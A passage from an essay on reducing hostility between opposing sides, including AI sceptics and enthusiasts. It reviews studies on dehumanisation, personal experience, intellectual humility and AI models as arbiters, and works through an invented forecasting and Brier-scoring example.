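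|---|---|---|
| Seeing them as less than human | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Disliking them | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Wanting to keep away from them | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Willingness to harm democracy or the country to hurt them | 0.10 | 0.06 (not statistically significant) |

An effect of 0.56 means the average reader of the text saw opponents as more human than about 71% of the people who had not read it. A week later, that figure had fallen to about 63%. The comparison group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from raising the subject, which might remind people that it is rude to describe others as less than human. The effects were weaker among Republicans, whose dislike of their opponents had returned after a week.

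These corrections can work only where people are mistaken. An earlier correction, about how Muslims see Americans, had no effect on dehumanisation in four of five studies by other researchers, perhaps because the participants did not dehumanise Muslims much to begin with.

Many improvements in how people feel about opponents have lasted less than a week. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies and found that they improved feelings towards the other party by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. The gain faded within two weeks. Sean Westwood, the senior researcher, blames political and media systems that reward outrage (*Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Dartmouth, 2025). Someone who reads one kind message and then returns to a feed full of insults will presumably go back to their old opinions.

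In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues compared the treatments in one experiment with 32,059 Americans. They found that correcting false beliefs about rivals was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. But most of this research measures hostility, and people can feel warmer towards their opponents without knowing any more about them.

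AI sceptics and AI-risk advocates could easily look up each other's views in the same way. A risk advocate who thinks sceptics see no danger might be surprised that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of some terrible outcome over the next thousand years at about 30%.

### Personal experience and humility

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect an opposing moral opinion, and 56% said facts while 21% said personal experience. In the experiments that followed, however, personal experiences earned more respect than facts.

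In one study, 177 people read about opponents on taxes, coal and guns. Some opponents based their views on facts they had learned, and others on personal experience, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations. Readers rated those with personal experience as more rational (4.78 against 4.13) and respected them more (4.90 against 4.46). The researchers then had an assistant pose as a passer-by and argue about guns with 153 people in public places in North Carolina. Independent judges rated the recorded replies, and people again treated the assistant as more rational when he argued from experience. In a sample of 1,565 people, using real statistics and stories, the gap in perceived rationality was smaller but still clear (4.13 against 3.79).

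The experience had to be relevant to the issue. Someone who opposed gun control because his business had gone bankrupt won no more respect than someone who quoted statistics. Experiences of harm earned the most respect, and people who had suffered the harm themselves earned more than people whose friends had.

These were experiments, so the stories did increase respect. Kubin and colleagues think they did so by making the speaker seem more rational, but they inferred this from correlations between the ratings, because nobody varied perceived rationality by itself. The researchers also compared comments on 194 YouTube videos about abortion and found warmer comments under personal stories than under factual videos, but this could be because the two kinds of video attract different viewers.

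People seem more rational to their opponents when they offer an anecdote than when they cite statistics, which is a little worrying. A story about one stray bullet is much weaker evidence about gun policy than national murder rates are, so some of this extra respect may be a mistake. The same could happen in debates about AI. A translator's account of losing her clients is moving and may be true, but it doesn't show what has happened to translators in general. It does explain how she came to her view, which makes it harder to put that view down to malice or stupidity. This is partly why Ballantyne and Ditto recommend asking opponents about their experiences.

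*Intellectual humility*, the readiness to recognise that one may be wrong, is also associated with better behaviour in disputes. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict*, found this in quarrels with friends, relatives and colleagues. *Intellectual humility and the learning sciences* cites studies in which people who were humbler about politics felt less hostility to the other party and responded more to information from the opposing side. Because these are correlations, humility may make people fairer, or people with calm lives and reasonable colleagues may find it easier to be humble.

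One experiment did make people debate more humbly, by having them first write about the value that mattered most to them. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (Hanel, Roy and colleagues, 2023), 303 people, most of them young and many of them students, debated England's university tuition fees of £9,250 a year in small groups. Beforehand, half the groups wrote about their most important value, and the other half wrote about which drinks they liked. The idea was that people who feel secure about themselves have less need to defend their opinions. Linguists who didn't know which groups were which coded the recordings for signs of arrogance and humility, such as interrupting, hedging and agreeing.

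The participants had also filled in a questionnaire about their own humility, and their answers were unrelated to how humbly they debated. People who say they are open to other views may not be open in an argument, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such questionnaires. The experiment also didn't test whether the humbler debaters judged their opponents more accurately.

### Can an AI model arbitrate?

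Two people who distrust each other might ask an AI model which of them is right. The model has no personal stake in the dispute, but their prompt can still bias its answer. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models told to adopt a persona, such as a political affiliation, gave answers biased in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Personas can also worsen reasoning on non-political questions. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models told to answer as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than when told to answer as an able-bodied one. Telling a model that you are an AI sceptic is different from telling it to be one, but it would still be prudent to leave your own side out of the question.

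Pate and colleagues tested ten models without personas by repeating four experiments on political opinion that originally involved 8,558 people, including Bolsen's study of the energy law. If the models reasoned as people do, their opinions should have changed across the versions of each text as people's did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the models' average scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.42.

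This does not show that the models are fair, since they may have differed from people because they were erratic rather than less biased. Their opinions did not always follow from their own ratings of the arguments for and against a policy, which is a serious fault in a judge. Several answered so rarely in some versions that the researchers left them out of the comparison. Pate and colleagues also cite studies showing that most models lean left. The ten models were mostly small and are no longer recent, so today's best models might do better.

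Judging motives may be harder still. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can give the same judgments as people about whether an act was right but attribute different motives to the person who did it. Using models to judge disputes about AI also creates a conflict of interest. A model made by Anthropic is a questionable judge of whether Anthropic's chief executive is sincere, and so is one made by OpenAI, its competitor.

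A user can check a model for some of these biases with the method Kahan used on people, which is to keep the evidence the same and change only whom it favours. For example, the user can give the model the facts about a delayed training run, then give it the same facts in a new conversation with the companies' names exchanged. If the verdict on sincerity changes, it depended on the name. A model may also be more useful for filling in the premises of an argument than for judging the people who make it. Koçak and colleagues used models to supply the premises that podcast guests had left unstated. Two people who disagree could do the same with their own arguments and then debate the premises.

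### Working through a dispute about AI

In an invented example, Ida is an AI sceptic and her friend Jonas is an enthusiast. They argue about whether AI agents will soon be able to do most freelance computer work. Ida thinks Jonas has fallen for advertising, and Jonas thinks Ida is in denial.

*First, they write down what result would change their minds.* They choose the Remote Labor Index, on which the best AI agent succeeded at 41.3% of projects in November 2026, and each predicts the best score at the end of June 2027.

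| Record success rate | Ida | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% to 70% | 30% | 35% |
| Above 70% | 10% | 50% |

The table contains the likelihood ratios. A result above 70% is five times as probable on Jonas's view as on Ida's. If Ida is now 80% sure that her view is the better one (odds of 4 to 1), such a result should lower her confidence to 44% (odds of 4 to 5). A result below 50% should raise it to 94%, and anything in between should barely change it, leaving it at about 77%.

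The two sides also have to agree on the details before either knows whom they will help. They decide to count only human evaluators' judgements, because the automated judge gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the success rate that people did. They also agree whether a result that arrives in August counts as a miss or as nearly right, which Todd and AI Forecast Ledger disagree about.

Psychologists have tested something close to this step. In experiments Kunda reviewed, having to justify a judgement helped people only if they knew about it in advance. Ida's note serves a similar purpose. If the record reaches 75% and she then says the evaluators were always too generous, Jonas can point out that she accepted them in December.

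*Next, they score the predictions.* A common method is the *Brier score*. For each row, take the difference between the prediction and what happened (1 for the row that came true, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the record reaches 75%, the scores are:

Ida: 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26

Jonas: 0.15² + 0.35² + 0.5² ≈ 0.40

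Under this rule, people do best on average by stating their real opinion, so Ida gains nothing by exaggerating her doubts. They would need a few dozen predictions on different subjects to learn which of them is generally the better judge.

The evidence on keeping score is mixed. Todd says he did better after changing his method, but that is one person's account, and chess players overrate themselves despite their public ratings. A score can help someone who is willing to learn from it, but others can ignore it.

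*Each then states the other's case until the other accepts it.* Ida's first attempt is "Jonas believes the hype because he owns technology shares", and Jonas rejects it. Her second is that the success rate doubled about four times in just over a year, that agents now finish many projects they could not finish in 2025, and that they will soon manage most of the projects unless progress slows sharply. Jonas accepts this. He then writes that Ida has noticed that the index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, and that doing a project well once is different from being someone a client can rely on. Ida accepts that, and adds that AI has had no large effect on employment so far.

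It seems fairly clear by now that Jonas has been talking about what AI can do and Ida about whether it will replace freelancers. They could both be right. Their wager on the index will settle only his question, so to settle hers they need a second prediction, perhaps about how much clients spend on human freelancers.

Of the experiments described so far, the one by Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues is closest to this step. It found that exposure to opposing reasons improved people's impressions of their opponents. The results may not carry over exactly, because reading an opponent's reasons takes less effort than writing them out and letting him correct the draft. A better impression also need not bring agreement. Eight weeks of debate barely moved the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups closer together, so Ida may describe Jonas's case perfectly and still put only 10% on his favourite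 outcome.
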